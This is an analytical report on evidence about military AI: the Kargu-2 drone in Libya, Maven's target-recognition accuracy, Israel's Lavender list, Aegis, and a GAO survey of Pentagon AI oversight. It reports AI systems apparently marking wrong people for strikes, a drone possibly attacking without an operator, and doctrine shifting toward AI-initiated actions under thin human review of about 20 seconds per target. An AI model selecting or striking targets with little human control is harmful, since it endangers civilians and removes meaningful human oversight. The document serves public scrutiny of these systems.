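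STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied in June 2021 that the drone could select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had a reason to advertise the drone's autonomy to buyers, and then a reason to play down the story once it attracted bad publicity, so neither its advertising nor his denial is good evidence of what happened in Libya.

Wreckage could prove that a Kargu-2 was present, but probably not whether it was operating autonomously. To establish that, investigators would need the drone's stored settings, recordings of its radio traffic or a credible account from the crew. The question remains publicly unresolved. Even a confirmed autonomous attack would not show how often the drone could tell soldiers from civilians.

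### The operational test office's fiscal 2025 report

An official test of an autonomous weapon with ordinary troops would be far better evidence than any of this. The latest annual report from DOT&E, published in March 2026, has chapters on several uncrewed aircraft programmes, including the Navy's MQ-25 and the Army's Air Launched Effects (small drones launched from larger aircraft).

The office also covers programmes that are still planning their tests, so a chapter may not contain a verdict. An MQ-25 prototype refuelled a Navy fighter in 2021, but Boeing had not flown the first aircraft of the production design by the end of fiscal 2025, so full operational trials were still to come. Because the MQ-25 is a tanker, testing it will provide evidence about autonomous flight near ships and other aircraft, but not about choosing targets.

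The report's closest match to an autonomous weapon in service may be the Navy's Aegis combat system, whose modernisation it covers in a chapter without "autonomous" or "uncrewed" in its title. In one of its modes, Aegis can detect incoming missiles and fire at them unless the crew intervenes. The Navy has tested such defences for decades and can use target missiles whose position it knows. The results are a poor guide to how the example munition would perform, because a missile flying at a ship at high speed over open sea is much easier to distinguish from civilian traffic than a troop carrier is from a bus. Even so, Aegis crews have shot at friendly and civilian aircraft.

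DOT&E also plans to work with industry to build diagnostics into software-heavy systems so that faults show up early. The diagnostics could supply the running hours and failure counts missing from the drone boats' record, if the office can keep the data and publish at least the totals.

### AI targeting aids and who decides

Targeting aids are computer systems that find or rank possible targets for people to approve. They are not autonomous weapons, because a person still orders the strike. They also deserve separate treatment because they can influence thousands of attacks by weapons that have themselves passed every test.

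In June 2026 Bloomberg reported, in an article republished by NDTV, that officials had approved revised American targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The doctrine describes a future shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns against over-reliance on AI. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets". This is compatible with the doctrine because the official was describing current systems, but outsiders can't check the details because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

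### Maven

Maven, the Pentagon's best-known targeting aid, began in 2017. It automatically finds and identifies objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). The latest public accuracy figures, reported in War on the Rocks, come from evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. As of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Bloomberg reported at the time that Maven's accuracy fell to around 30% in snow.

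These figures are useful mainly as a warning that conditions matter. They don't include the number of images, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. If testers used 50 tanks, a score of 60% would be compatible with a true rate from 46% to 72%. With 5,000 tanks, the range would be about 59% to 61%. The figures also leave out false alarms.

The two percentages also don't predict how well analysts work with Maven. If analysts examine every image and Maven adds tanks they overlooked, the team could find up to about 94% of the tanks, assuming that the analysts' misses are independent of the software's. If they examine only what Maven has marked, the team can find at most 60%. The second method is much faster, so staff under pressure will tend to adopt it.

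Intelligence officials aim to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with Maven, according to War on the Rocks. Researchers at Georgetown University reported in 2024 that a targeting staff of about 20 people using Maven had matched the output of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, with no breaks.

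Maven may have improved a lot since 2024, but the Pentagon has no independent system for measuring this. War on the Rocks points out that nobody outside the programme can tell whether the gap with human analysts has closed, widened or reversed. Maven helped to produce targets for the 2026 campaign against Iran, which involved 13,000 strikes over 38 days. If 1% of those strikes had hit a wrongly identified target, there would have been 130 such errors.

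Investigations could provide some of the missing evidence. The Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. The account NDTV carried doesn't connect the strike to an AI tool. Investigators could still set a valuable precedent by publishing whether software proposed the target, how old its data were and what the people who approved the strike saw.

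### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli military system that became public in April 2024 through an article by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers, all anonymous, told him that the system rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly checking that the target was a man.

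According to the officers, the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff had manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had marked. The staff found that about 90% of the sample belonged to Hamas.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is a militant. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. No outsider appears to have examined the software or the sample, so the public can't settle the dispute.

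If the sample was as the officers described it, it supports only a narrow claim. With 300 people and a result of 90%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 93%. For a list of 37,000, that would mean roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people were wrongly marked. A larger sample would narrow the range but would not solve several bigger problems.

The accuracy figure depends partly on how the checkers decided who was a militant. If they relied on the same intercepted calls and records as the software, they would tend to repeat its mistakes. In an extreme case, if 20% of the marks were wrong and the checkers mistakenly confirmed half of those, they would report 90% accuracy when the true figure was 80%. The officers said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name. Whether a check counted some of these people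 as errors could depend on how it defined a member of a militant group.

The sample also covers only the threshold in force when the staff drew it, and the officers said that commanders changed the rating at which the system marked someone. For example, if 20,000 marks were 90% correct and a lower threshold added 17,000 more that were 70% correct, the accuracy of the whole list would fall to 81%, and the number of people wrongly marked would rise from 2,000 to 7,100.

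Even a perfect list of militants would not show that the strikes hit them. A person may have given his phone to someone else or left the house before the bomb arrived. The sample also contains no information about bystanders. The officers said that during the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a single low-ranking militant. The military disputed this. A strike on a correctly identified target can therefore kill mostly civilians.

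A reviewer with 20 seconds could catch an error such as a woman's name on a list of men, but could hardly catch a policeman wrongly listed because his phone records resembled a militant's. Multiplying Lavender's error rate by an assumed catch rate would therefore be unjustified.

### GAO's survey of ten AI projects

For its October 2026 review, GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher.

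The answers concern how organisations managed the projects. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds some details to the earlier press accounts:

| Question | Answers from ten respondents |
|---|---|
| Had the office identified operational risks? | Six had and four had not |
| Did requirements match the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets? | Four reported that theirs did not |
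| Would anyone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | Seven expected so and three did not know |
| Had the organisation set up oversight bodies? | Nine had done so or begun |

The tenets are six guidelines from a 2021 memo on topics such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. KJZZ reports that most respondents had taken at least first steps to follow them.

An office that has looked carefully at a target recogniser will usually find some risks. The four offices that identified none may have simpler projects or may not have looked hard enough, so the six projects with identified risks are not necessarily the more dangerous ones.

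According to EconoTimes, GAO cautioned that ten projects are too few to represent the whole department. If the auditors had chosen the ten at random, three uncertain answers would be consistent with a share of anywhere from about 7% to 65% across all projects. They did not, so even that range is unreliable. The respondents were also describing their own organisations' work.

The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, so it can't show the effects of the January 2026 strategy to speed up the department's adoption of AI. It also fell within a gap in meetings of the Pentagon's council for responsible AI. Oliverio reports that, during that gap, officials from four organisations ran into problems the council might have helped to solve, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April 2026.

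A future survey may be hard to compare with this one because the meaning of "responsible AI" is changing. According to GAO, the January strategy stated that responsible AI should use models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. A project could meet that requirement even if nobody had measured its error rate.

### What is unpublished and what was probably never measured

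This record has four recurring problems. Sources give counts of hits or failures without the number of attempts, and many of the figures come from the systems' makers. Few sources describe the conditions, such as the strength of the jamming or the amount of snow. Secrecy prevents outsiders from finding out whether better evidence exists.

Some of the missing evidence probably sits in official or company files. Software usually records commands and faults automatically, and Ukraine has a scheme that rewards units for hits they confirm on film. Other facts are probably missing even from secret files because nobody was in a position to observe them. This division is a judgement based on how each system works:

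| System | Probably measured but unpublished | Probably never measured |
|---|---|---|
| Navy drone boats | Running hours and failures for each software version | How often a boat that stops in busy waters would cause a collision |
| Guided drones in Ukraine | Confirmed hits, and launches by some units | How often guided drones hit the wrong vehicle after losing their link |
| Kargu-2 | The maker's tests of its recognition software | How accurately it chose targets in Libya, if it chose any |
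| Maven | More recent accuracy tests | The share of strikes in Iran that hit a wrongly identified target |
| Lavender | The size of the sample and the rules for checking it | How many people died because of a wrong mark |

A government could publish the information in the first column or let cleared auditors examine it. The second column includes things nobody has measured, such as the rate of wrongful strikes, so openness alone would not be enough. Someone has to collect new evidence, for example by filming randomly chosen launches or investigating a random sample of past strikes.

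Governments have good reasons to keep some test results secret, since an enemy who learned that a certain jammer halves a munition's hit rate would build more of those jammers. But a government could usually reveal who ran a test, how many trials it included, which software version it covered and whether anyone counted wrongful strikes without helping an enemy much. These facts would let the public tell whether a result was being withheld or had never been measured.
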